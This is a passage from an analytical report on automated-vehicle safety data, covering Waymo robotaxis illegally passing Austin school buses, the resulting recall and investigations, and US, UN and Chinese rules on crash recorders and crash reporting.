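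The news from Atlanta led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to check its own video. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, a district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But all 519 of the district's buses had carried cameras since 2024, according to School Transportation News. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how the footage is reviewed. Software flags possible violations, staff at the camera company BusPatrol discard the doubtful ones, and district police make the final decision. The police then mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, in this case Waymo.

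Austin ISD told Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that it had found 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. In one video, a Waymo vehicle drives past a bus while a student who has just crossed in front of the vehicle is still in the road.

Waymo was also finding such events in its own data. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes one that field monitoring identified on 22 September, in which a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. The date matches the Atlanta case, but Waymo does not name the city. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its vehicles were passing extended stop arms. Waymo could therefore measure these violations without a crash or a complaint. It does not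 publish the rate or say when in October the analysis began, so it is unclear whether its engineers started before or after NHTSA did.

### Why the first fix did not end the violations

Waymo traced the problem to an interaction between two parts of its software. Its ADS had a long-standing feature to keep it from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. After that, the ADS sometimes treated its own vehicle as an obstruction when it had stopped for a school bus, and drove on.

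Waymo installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The district's counts can be divided by the software in use:

| Period | Violations in Austin | Software on Waymo's vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Start of school year to 5 November 2025 | 14 | Before the fix |
| After 5 November, to 14 November | 5 | Some with the fix, some without |
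| 15 November to mid-January 2026 | 5 | Fix on every vehicle from 17 November |

The district cited the middle group as proof that the update was not working, because Waymo had written on 5 November that it had made software changes. But Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November, so some or all of those five vehicles may still have had the old software. Investigators need the exact software version on each vehicle to settle this, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for it.

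The last group of violations is better evidence. A district official said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that a violation on 1 December showed the changes had not solved the problem. On 19 December, a Waymo vehicle passed a bus as a child prepared to cross the street to board it, according to Education Week (2026). School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that the district had confirmed 24 violations in total by mid-January.

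The fix may still have helped. Allowing for about three weeks of holidays, the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced roughly eight in this last period instead of five. But even if the rate had not changed, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be about one in five.

Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos, because many show vehicles that never visibly stopped or even slowed. The recall report partly supports this. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the district's first 19 violations either had another cause or had not led to a citation that Waymo knew of. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the first 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. If any of them happened in August, that would also count against Waymo's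 explanation, because most of the fleet did not yet have the release that Waymo blames.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the recall fixed the problem and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In the district's published count up to January, most came before the fix, so NHTSA probably has cases from later months, other cities or Waymo's own monitoring. NHTSA's total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Without the total and the number of buses that Waymo's vehicles met, it is hard to judge from NHTSA's statement how well the fix worked. The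 period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if the rate had halved.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The NTSB is still investigating, and in the spring it added an event from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

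### The wrong answer from remote assistance

In at least one case, a human at Waymo gave the vehicle bad advice. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin approached an oncoming school bus that had stopped on an undivided street to pick up students. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, and the Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for it.

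The vehicle then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other cars passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo vehicle moved. The NTSB has not published similar details about the other events, so it is not known how many involved remote staff.

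This failure differs from the one in the recall. The vehicle had stopped correctly and then moved because of the answer. Nothing indicates that it was trying to get out of the bus's way. Correcting how the software treats priority vehicles would not have prevented this failure.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that remote staff do not drive its vehicles or watch them continuously. They answer questions, and the ADS can use or reject their advice. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the Austin event casts doubt on companies' assurances that their systems ignore dangerous advice. This criticism is fair because a vehicle asks for help when it is unsure, so it often has little evidence of its own for rejecting a wrong answer.

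Investigators need the whole exchange, including the exact question, to find out what went wrong. Waymo's question combined two facts, so "No" could mean that the vehicle ahead was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The agent may not have realised that the vehicle would pass the bus if the answer was "No". If the wording caused the mistake, the remedy would be to reword the question, and retraining the agent would achieve little.

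The remote agent could judge only what was on the screen. A strobing light is dark in many individual frames, and a stop arm seen edge-on is easy to miss. The record should therefore contain the images as the agent saw them, at the same resolution and frame rate, as well as the originals from the vehicle. After the Cruise crash, investigators could not establish exactly what remote staff had seen.

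The record also needs to show when the vehicle captured the images, when the agent received the question, when the agent answered and when the vehicle acted. Suppose a vehicle sends its question just before a bus extends its stop arm, and the answer arrives eight seconds later. "No" would have been correct for the images the agent saw, but the stop arm would have been out by the time the vehicle received the answer. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, staff took longer than usual to answer because Waymo's vehicles sent so many requests to confirm that they could cross darkened junctions.

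Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the Michigan agent outdated information. Ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation, because Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and the stop arms were still out after the agent answered. But the median doesn't show how long the worst delays were, and it excludes the time the agent took to decide.

Finally, investigators need the ADS's estimate of the probability that the signals were active, both before and after the agent's answer. If the estimate was 90% before the answer, Waymo should find out why one word from the agent outweighed it. If it was only 50%, the cameras or the software that interprets their images need attention too.

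NHTSA's request to Waymo covers part of this, including the time of each request for assistance and all video of the assistance given. In a separate investigation of a Waymo vehicle that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA also asked where the remote staff were and how long the connection delay was. Waymo withheld its answers from the public version of its reply. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to say how often remote staff help their vehicles. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how rare wrong answers like the one in Austin are.

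### How to save events that are not crashes

The obvious trigger for these events is the vehicle passing a school bus whose signals are active, but this works only if the vehicle recognises the signals correctly. In the January event, the ADS may have accepted the agent's answer and marked the signals as inactive, in which case the trigger would not have fired.

It would be safer to save data whenever the vehicle passes a stopped school bus, regardless of how the ADS classifies the bus's signals. Staff or slower, more accurate software could then review the images for violations. NHTSA asked Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, which would be a reasonable length for these recordings. A remote-assistance question that mentions a school bus should also trigger a recording. Regulators disagree about whether recorders should have to save near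 misses, but a company that operates its own fleet can save them without being required to.

Waymo's monitoring will still miss some violations, for example when the vehicle mistakes the bus for a lorry. The cameras on the buses can catch these because they do not depend on the vehicle's perception. They can also be used to estimate how many violations nobody has found. Suppose Waymo's monitoring finds 20 violations in a city, the bus cameras find 24, and 16 are on both lists. Waymo has found 16 of the cameras' 24, or two-thirds. If it finds the same share of all violations, there were 20 ÷ ⅔ = 30 in total. The two lists together contain 28 of them, so two were missed by both. The estimate will be too low if the same conditions, such as heavy rain, hide violations from both.

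The vehicle's data must still exist when the outside evidence arrives. The last of the district's first 19 violations was on 14 November, but the district learned of three of the 19 only after 18 November. If a vehicle had overwritten its detailed log after three days, the bus video might show the violation, but nobody could find out why it happened.

### From school-bus data to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, companies link the claims in that argument to safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence contradicts the claim, and the company has to correct the vehicle, restrict its use or revise the argument.

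A school-bus indicator could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle stops for a school bus with active signals and stays stopped until they end |
| Indicator | Violations per 10,000 encounters with such buses |
| Threshold | 1 per 10,000 |
| Response | Wait behind or opposite every stopped school bus, whatever its signals; if violations continue, stay off the road when school buses are running |

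Suppose Waymo's vehicles in one city meet 1,000 of these buses a week. At the threshold rate, they would average 0.4 violations in four weeks, and the chance of three or more would be under 1%, so the company could begin the response after three violations in four weeks. At the rate of 1.5 a week that Austin measured, three violations would take about two weeks. If the fault appeared in mid-September, the response would have begun around the end of the month, more than a month before Waymo began installing its fix.

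Showing that a repair has worked takes far longer. If there are no violations in *n* encounters, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the vehicles would need 30,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 30 weeks in this example. Waymo reports no citations from March to November 2026, but that period contains only about 20 school weeks. It would show that the rate is below 1.5 in 10,000, and only if every violation had led to a citation. Many school buses outside Austin may not have cameras to record violations.

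Strictly, the count should also restart after any software release that could affect the behaviour, since a routine release caused the original fault. But Waymo probably updates its software too often to collect 30 weeks of driving on one version, so simulations and track tests with real school buses would have to provide much of the evidence before each release. The indicator would then be used to check whether those tests were realistic.

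The number of encounters is as important as the number of violations. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but no answer is public. The company also needs separate indicators for the steps the main claim depends on, such as recognising the signals and giving correct remote advice. Without them, the January violation would only add one to the total and would not show that the remote-assistance process needed repair.

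Setting the response in advance matters because a company has strong reasons to keep operating once a problem appears. Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop its service from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its vehicles would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would suspend service during those hours. Waymo declined and told the district that it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

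Waymo could reasonably object that a pause of eight hours a day would put some passengers into human-driven cars, which may be more dangerous. But Koopman also suggests less disruptive measures, including avoiding known bus stops at pick-up times and treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. The second would usually delay passengers only briefly, and Waymo seems to have had little reason not to adopt it after the first few violations.

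### What Waymo's crash rates can and cannot show

Waymo usually cites its crash record in its defence. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its vehicles had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That is a reduction of about 92%, which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo also reported in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They used police crash records and estimates of total traffic to compare Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas. They also adjusted for where Waymo drives and for injury crashes not reported to the police.

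This is strong evidence, even though it comes from the company. If the study had overestimated the human crash rate twofold, the reduction would still be 84%. The fleet's mileage has also grown quickly. Waymo claimed more than 100 million miles by January 2026, according to Koopman, and by February its vehicles were driving over four million miles a week.

But an overall crash rate is a poor measure of whether vehicles obey one particular rule, because most illegal passes injure nobody. If one in 10,000 injured someone, a fleet could commit 1,000 violations and expect to cause only 0.1 injuries, too few to show up in the crash statistics. The law requires drivers to stop because children near a bus may run into the road unexpectedly, and a driver who is already stopped does not have to react in time to avoid them.

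For the same reason, the school-bus violations do not refute Waymo's crash rates. The behaviour in the recall caused no collisions, so the violations do not add to the number of crashes. Waymo's vehicles could injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do and still be worse at stopping for school buses.

It is uncertain whether Waymo vehicles do this more often than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses about 42 million times a year, according to a survey-based estimate in Education Week. Koopman divides Waymo's 24 violations by its fleet of about 200 vehicles in Austin, which gives 12 per 100 vehicles, against roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. But Waymo's national figures imply that each of its vehicles drives about 69,000 miles a year, nearly six times the 12,000 or so of a typical American car. Per mile, Waymo's rate would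 be about twice the human one, though this estimate is rough because it ignores how often each group meets a school bus.

Koopman's point about repeat offences is stronger. Austin's police said that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo's vehicles all run much the same software, so one vehicle's violation should have led to better behaviour across the fleet.

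Koopman calls the violations a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. This criticism is reasonable when applied to the claim that Waymo's testing catches known problems before release, because the violations continued after Waymo had identified a cause and installed a fix. It goes too far if it also dismisses Waymo's crash rates. Koopman objects that Waymo drove most of its miles with earlier software, and the August release showed that an update can impair an ability the fleet already had. Past crash rates are therefore weaker evidence of how safe the next release will be than of how safe the fleet has been so far.

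## United States rules on crash recorders and crash reports

US rules treat recording crash data and reporting crashes as separate duties. Part 563 of the federal motor vehicle safety regulations governs what a car's event data recorder saves. The Standing General Order requires companies to tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving automation. A company may therefore have to report a crash even though no rule required the car to record what the automation was doing. Waymo did not have to file a federal crash report when its vehicles passed stopped school buses, because none of them hit anything.

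### What a recorder must save

Part 563 sets standards for EDRs in light vehicles built since September 2012, but it does not require vehicles to have one. The lack of a requirement matters little in practice, because NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of passenger vehicles from the 2021 model year can record such data, according to the NTSB. The regulation covers only vehicles with a loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds (3,855 kg) and an unloaded weight of up to 5,500 pounds (2,495 kg), so it excludes heavy trucks and some large electric pickups.

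Every recorder that the regulation covers must save 15 items, including speed, accelerator and brake use, whether the driver's seat belt was buckled, the change in speed during the crash and the timing of the front airbags. Manufacturers may also record many other items, such as steering angle, but must use the standard format if they do.

In December 2024, NHTSA lengthened the required pre-crash recording from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 Hz. The speed record will grow from 11 values to 201, and for a car at 72 mph it will cover the last 644 m instead of 161 m. The amendment took effect on 17 January 2025, but manufacturers do not have to start phasing in the longer recording until September 2028.

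Twenty seconds of data will often show how a dangerous situation developed, for example whether a driver had already braked once. But the amendment did not add any automation data. With the longer recording, the EDR in the San Antonio Ford would probably have held another 15 seconds of nearly constant speed, but no record of whether BlueCruise or the driver was maintaining it.

### Which crashes companies must report

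NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies only to companies that NHTSA has served with it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the reporting programme, gives their number as 106.

A crash is reportable only if the automation was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the automation on also counts. The crash can be reportable even if the automated vehicle touched nothing, as long as its braking, steering or other behaviour allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash.

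| Result of the crash | Partial automation | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle involved | 5 days | 5 days |
| Any vehicle needs towing | No report | 5 days |
| Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
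| Other crashes with less damage, if the ADS vehicle was alone or struck something | No report | 15th of the next month |

Before June 2025, a tow-away alone made a partial automation crash reportable. The amended order limits this trigger to ADS vehicles, although the NTSB still describes tow-aways as a trigger for partial automation crashes. If reports of these crashes fell after the change, the narrower rule could be part of the reason.

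"Notice" includes allegations that the company has not verified, such as a news story or a lawsuit, so companies cannot wait to finish their own investigation before reporting. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The previous version of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the reasons for the change. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after especially serious crashes. NHTSA says valuable information is more likely to disappear if companies take longer than five days to report, but the order does not require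 them to preserve the vehicle's data in the meantime.

On the form, companies identify the vehicle and state which type of automation was engaged, how serious the injuries were, how the vehicle was moving before the crash and whether airbags deployed. They also give some information about the road surface and scene, state what data are available, and describe the crash in a narrative. If they later learn something materially new about any of nine fields, including the narrative, they must send an update by the 15th of the next month. The form does not include the vehicle's recorded data, which NHTSA has to request separately.

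### What a published report leaves out

Companies can request confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its designers intended, and the narrative. In the narrative, a company must bracket the specific words it wants withheld and justify the request. NHTSA publishes the reports each month after removing this material and personal information.

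The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical crash narrative from Atlanta in September 2026. At 3:46 am, a Waymo vehicle was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane with its ADS engaged. Another car moved into the lane and hit it from behind, and a passenger in the Waymo vehicle alleged a moderate injury. The marker "[XXX]" replaces the day and the street names. NHTSA's order prescribes a different label for business information, so these deletions are probably meant to protect privacy.

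Waymo reported the crash in the monthly category. Under the reporting thresholds, this implies that nobody went to hospital, no airbag deployed and no vehicle needed towing. It also means the expected damage was probably above $1,000, because the other car struck the Waymo vehicle.

The narrative omits how long the Waymo vehicle had been stationary. It would be equally accurate if the vehicle had been waiting for a minute or had stopped abruptly a second earlier, but only the abrupt stop would suggest a problem with its driving. The narrative also omits the other car's speed and whether the ADS detected that car approaching. Without the day and the streets, a reader would find it hard to match the crash to a police report or camera footage that might supply these facts.

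The narrative is also Waymo's own account. NHTSA can investigate further but does not verify each report before publishing it. The Machine Record's copy has two different report numbers, so anyone relying on it should check NHTSA's original file.

### Why Tesla has filed most of the reports

The NTSB counted the partial automation reports that companies filed from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439, about 85% of the total. The next two companies filed 99 and 60, eight others filed between 10 and 31 each, and nine filed fewer than 10 each.

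These numbers depend heavily on how companies learn about crashes. Tesla listed telematics as its source for 83% of its reports. Ford listed telematics for only two of its 35 reports, and its telematics programmes do not transmit airbag deployments. One of those two reports involved a test of a system still in development, and according to the other's description, the driver told Ford about the crash. Ford listed drivers or their representatives as the source for 16 of the 35, which suggests that it hears about many crashes only if someone contacts it.

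Suppose two companies' cars each have 1,000 reportable crashes. One company learns of 900 through automatic messages, while the other learns of 50 from drivers. The first company's record looks 18 times worse, although its cars are no more dangerous and NHTSA knows far more about them.

The NTSB's percentages give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. About a quarter of all reports, or roughly 750, came from sources other than telematics, and Tesla filed about 415 of those. Counting only these reports, Tesla's share falls from 85% to a little over half. This is not a fair comparison either, because customers would have told Tesla about some of the crashes that telematics found first.

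Even a complete count of crashes would not show which system is safest without the distance cars drove with each system engaged. The NTSB cites a study of nine carmakers, not including Tesla, in which 54% of 2023 models had lane centring, so Tesla is far from the only company with many such cars on the road. But the study measured how many cars had the equipment, and drivers may use one company's system much more than another's.

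NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order, but it can ask for it when it investigates a company. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of possible defects and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Omitting mileage is reasonable if the aim is to find individual crashes that deserve attention. But a low number of reported crashes is ambiguous even for that purpose, because the company may have had few crashes or may not know about others.

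Crash totals for ADS vehicles have different problems. ADS operators usually monitor their whole fleet, so they are less likely to miss a crash, but they must report minor damage that makers of partial automation do not have to report. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies labelled partial automation as an ADS, or the reverse. NHTSA says it is working with them to correct this. Its charts now classify crashes by the system engaged at the time, whereas its older ADS charts counted crashes of vehicles equipped with an ADS.

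### Nine years of NTSB recommendations

The NTSB first asked for automation data after a Tesla using Autopilot was in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. The agency can recommend rules but cannot impose them.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The NTSB asks the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need, and NHTSA to make sure new vehicles capture them |
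| 2020 | The NTSB classifies the lack of action as unacceptable |
| 2021 | NHTSA issues the Standing General Order |
| 2022 | NHTSA proposes longer EDR recordings; the NTSB objects that the proposal does not adequately address partial automation |
| Autumn 2024 | NHTSA plans to seek comments on adding partial automation data to Part 563 |
| December 2024 | NHTSA adopts the 20-second recording |
| 2025 | NHTSA drops the plan to add partial automation data |
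| March 2026 | The NTSB closes its 2017 recommendations as unacceptable and replaces them |

The NTSB calls the inaction "alarming" because the European Union already requires recorders to capture the status of safety systems. The Standing General Order met part of the 2017 request by making companies report crashes, but those reports cannot include data that the car did not record.

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to have a driver monitoring system that adds up short glances away from the road and can distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It also asked NHTSA to require a telematics system that notifies the manufacturer of reportable crashes, which would reduce the differences between Tesla's and Ford's reporting. Finally, it asked NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that recorders save, at a minimum, whether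 the automation was available and engaged, any refusal to engage, the alerts the driver received, and system faults.

Putting the automation data under Part 563 would help police considerably, because they could read the data with a commercially available tool. In the Ford crashes, police needed Ford's help to find out whether the automation was on.

But a recorder that saved the new data only under the existing trigger would still miss many collisions with pedestrians. The NTSB's minimum list also omits the objects that the car detected. The listed data would show that BlueCruise was on in the Philadelphia crash, but not when the car detected the stopped Elantra.

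In 2017, the NTSB also recommended that companies report how many miles their vehicles drove with automation on. It closed that recommendation with the others, and its 2026 recommendations do not mention mileage. If NHTSA adopted all the 2026 recommendations, it would receive more complete crash counts but still could not calculate crash rates from them.

The NTSB asked for a reply within 90 days, by mid-July. In late May, NHTSA sought approval to continue the reporting programme for another three years and kept the order unchanged, without a telematics requirement.

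### The case against wider duties

NHTSA's main objection to collecting more is the burden on companies. It expects the current order to take them 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. Its supporting statement estimates the labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or about $250 per report. The average of $22,000 a year per company is little for a large carmaker. It would be a greater burden for a start-up, although a small fleet also has fewer crashes to report.

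NHTSA's cost estimate assumes 3,704 new partial automation reports a year, whereas the NTSB's count implies an average of about 640 a year up to the end of 2025. NHTSA says its figure is consistent with the number of reports it has received under the amended order, so either reporting has risen very sharply or the two agencies are counting differently. If NHTSA's figure is too high, its cost estimate is too high as well.

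The $2.4 million covers only the preparation of reports. New recorders and telematics would add costs that NHTSA does not estimate in its documents on the order. Cars like Ford's, which already record automation data and communicate with the manufacturer, might need little extra hardware.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), whose members make about 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, has commented on the order since its first year. In 2026, the group questioned NHTSA's estimates of the order's burden and asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA kept both the estimates and the deadline, noting that companies can correct an early report later. Some companies had argued that the old one-day deadline made errors more likely, which was fair because basic facts about a crash can take more than a day to establish.

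Duplicate reports were another complaint. Under earlier versions, the carmaker, the software developer and the fleet operator might all report the same crash. NHTSA found the extra reports had little value and sometimes made one crash look like several. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. This avoids a lot of repetition but also removes a possible check, because a second company that has not seen the first report may not realise that its own information differs.

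Companies' strongest argument for confidentiality is that details of the software could help competitors. NHTSA accepts this argument for the three fields but rejects it for the rest of the form, because the public can already get most of that information from police reports and crash databases. Withholding the narrative hurts readers most, since it is the only field that explains how a crash happened. Tesla's much broader requests for confidentiality in the poor-visibility investigation concerned engineering data, which the order does not collect.

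NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work, and said that minor collisions are less likely to yield useful information. It relies on complaints and news reports to learn about unreported events. It learned about the school bus incident in Atlanta this way, but only because someone filmed or noticed the vehicle and a journalist took an interest.

Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA replied that verification would delay the reports, and that it wants the first account while the evidence is fresh. It could avoid the delay by checking a random sample of filed reports against the vehicles' data each year. Companies would then know that an omission like Cruise's might be discovered.

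### Plans for permanent rules

NHTSA plans to turn the Standing General Order into a permanent regulation. The proposal was on the Department of Transportation's agenda in spring 2025, according to the law firm Sidley. By then, NHTSA had withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating and overseeing vehicles with an ADS. A congressional committee has told NHTSA to report twice a year on its work on automated vehicles, and NHTSA has submitted three reports so far.

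The government has since concentrated on how automated vehicles drive. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for their driving behaviour. Sidley's account of the 2025 agenda describes an early stage of this work, in which NHTSA would define the driving skills an ADS needs and choose measures of how safely vehicles perform each one. NHTSA could not use the Standing General Order to measure how safely vehicles stop for school buses, because the order does not collect data on violations or encounters with the buses.

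## United Nations and Chinese rules on recorders for automated driving

No federal rule in the United States requires a vehicle to record what its automation was doing. In June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which both require vehicles with an ADS to record this information in a DSSAD. Neither covers partial automation, so neither would have applied to the Ford and Tesla cars. China's own mandatory standard for these recorders took effect in January 2026.

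### Two texts with different legal force

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement on type approval, under which a government authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it, and other countries that apply the regulation accept that approval. The United States is outside this agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it belongs to the 1998 agreement that produced GTR No. 26. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. GTR No. 26 therefore does not apply in the United States until NHTSA writes its own rule.

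The June vote did not bring Regulation No. 185 into force either. The regulation was still a draft in a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. It takes effect six months after the notice unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object, so the likely date is around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that this would take about a month. Members that object do not have to apply the regulation.

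| Rule | Vehicles | What the recorder saves | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Vehicles with automated lane keeping | Event flags | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation No. 160 | Cars and vans | Vehicle motion and driver input around a crash (EDR) | In force; changes under negotiation |
| UN Regulation No. 169 | Lorries and buses | EDR data, with different triggers | In force; changes under negotiation |
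| UN Regulation No. 185 | Cars, vans, buses, lorries and some small four-wheelers with an ADS | Event flags and time-series data | Likely to take effect around 30 January 2027 |
| GTR No. 26 | Passenger and goods vehicles with an ADS | Event flags and time-series data | Approved; each country decides how to adopt it |
| GB 44497-2024 | Cars, buses and lorries with an ADS, in China | Automated driving data | In effect since 1 January 2026 |

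Engineers who design a recorder from one of the many drafts could get the requirements wrong. The version that negotiators adopted early in 2026 still had unsettled passages in square brackets. In May, experts found that content they had already agreed on was missing from the text, and they restored it. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules, lists a further change to the data recording specifications in June but does not describe it.

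### What Regulation No. 157 left out

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping, was the first UN regulation to require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It originally limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h and now allows it at up to 130 km/h. The recorder saves event flags for activation, deactivation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. Each flag has a date and a time accurate to one second.

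In Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, these flags would have shown that the ADS was on until just before the impact, but not that the object's classification kept changing or that braking was delayed. Timing is also a problem when investigators combine the flags with EDR data, because a car at 130 km/h travels 36 m in one second.

The new rules' provisions on the broader recorder began as guidelines that the World Forum endorsed in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). By May 2026, negotiators had moved the guidelines into an annex of the ADS rules and added general requirements to the main text, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

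Under UNECE's guidance, the event flags also cover fallback responses and any departure from the conditions in which the ADS is permitted to operate. Suppose an ADS that may drive only in clear weather enters fog. One flag would record when the ADS detected that it had left its permitted conditions, and another would record when its fallback began. If the flags were eight seconds apart, investigators would look for the cause of the delay. If neither flag appeared before the crash, the ADS probably never detected the fog, and investigators would need the time-series data to find out why.

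The definition of a detected object was one of the harder parts of the time-series requirements to settle. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom submitted a joint proposal on this and on data precision in February 2026, and negotiators approved definitions at the same session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). A broad definition would avoid the problem investigators had in Philadelphia, where Ford's module saved data only on the lead vehicle.

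At that session, negotiators also agreed on wording about power and communication failures. The San Antonio crash shows why such wording is needed, since nobody could establish whether a power failure had stopped Ford's module from saving its data.

A list of detected objects may be less informative for end-to-end systems, a newer design in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan raised the question of these systems in an October 2026 paper. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the paper mentions the difficulty of reproducing such a system's behaviour and of finding the root cause of an accident. An end-to-end model may still produce an object list, for example to show on the vehicle's display, but its driving decisions need not depend on that list. Investigators could then find a correctly detected pedestrian in the record and still not know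 why the car failed to brake. The original images would be more useful, because engineers could run the model on them again.

### Seven seconds of images on each side

In the draft that negotiators completed early in 2026, the table of time-series data had a blank entry for whether a recorder must save images. An April correction made images mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A matching correction covers the GTR. The June amendments changed the recording specifications again, so manufacturers should confirm the interval in the official text.

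A 14-second recording would have covered most of the important events in the two ADS crashes with pedestrians. In Tempe, the system first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and she entered the neighbouring lane 3.9 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, the images would have started about a second after the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk. They would have shown the Nissan hitting her and the Cruise vehicle moving again 1.83 seconds after its own collision, but would have ended 1.8 seconds before the Cruise vehicle finally stopped.

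The requirement is less suitable for hazards that develop slowly, such as fog. The number of images per second, their resolution and the choice of cameras also matter. Cruise's forward cameras alone could not have shown the pedestrian's legs beside the car, and the NTSB could not tell for certain from the six tiny images from the Ford in Philadelphia whether the stopped car's lights were on.

### When does a deactivation begin?

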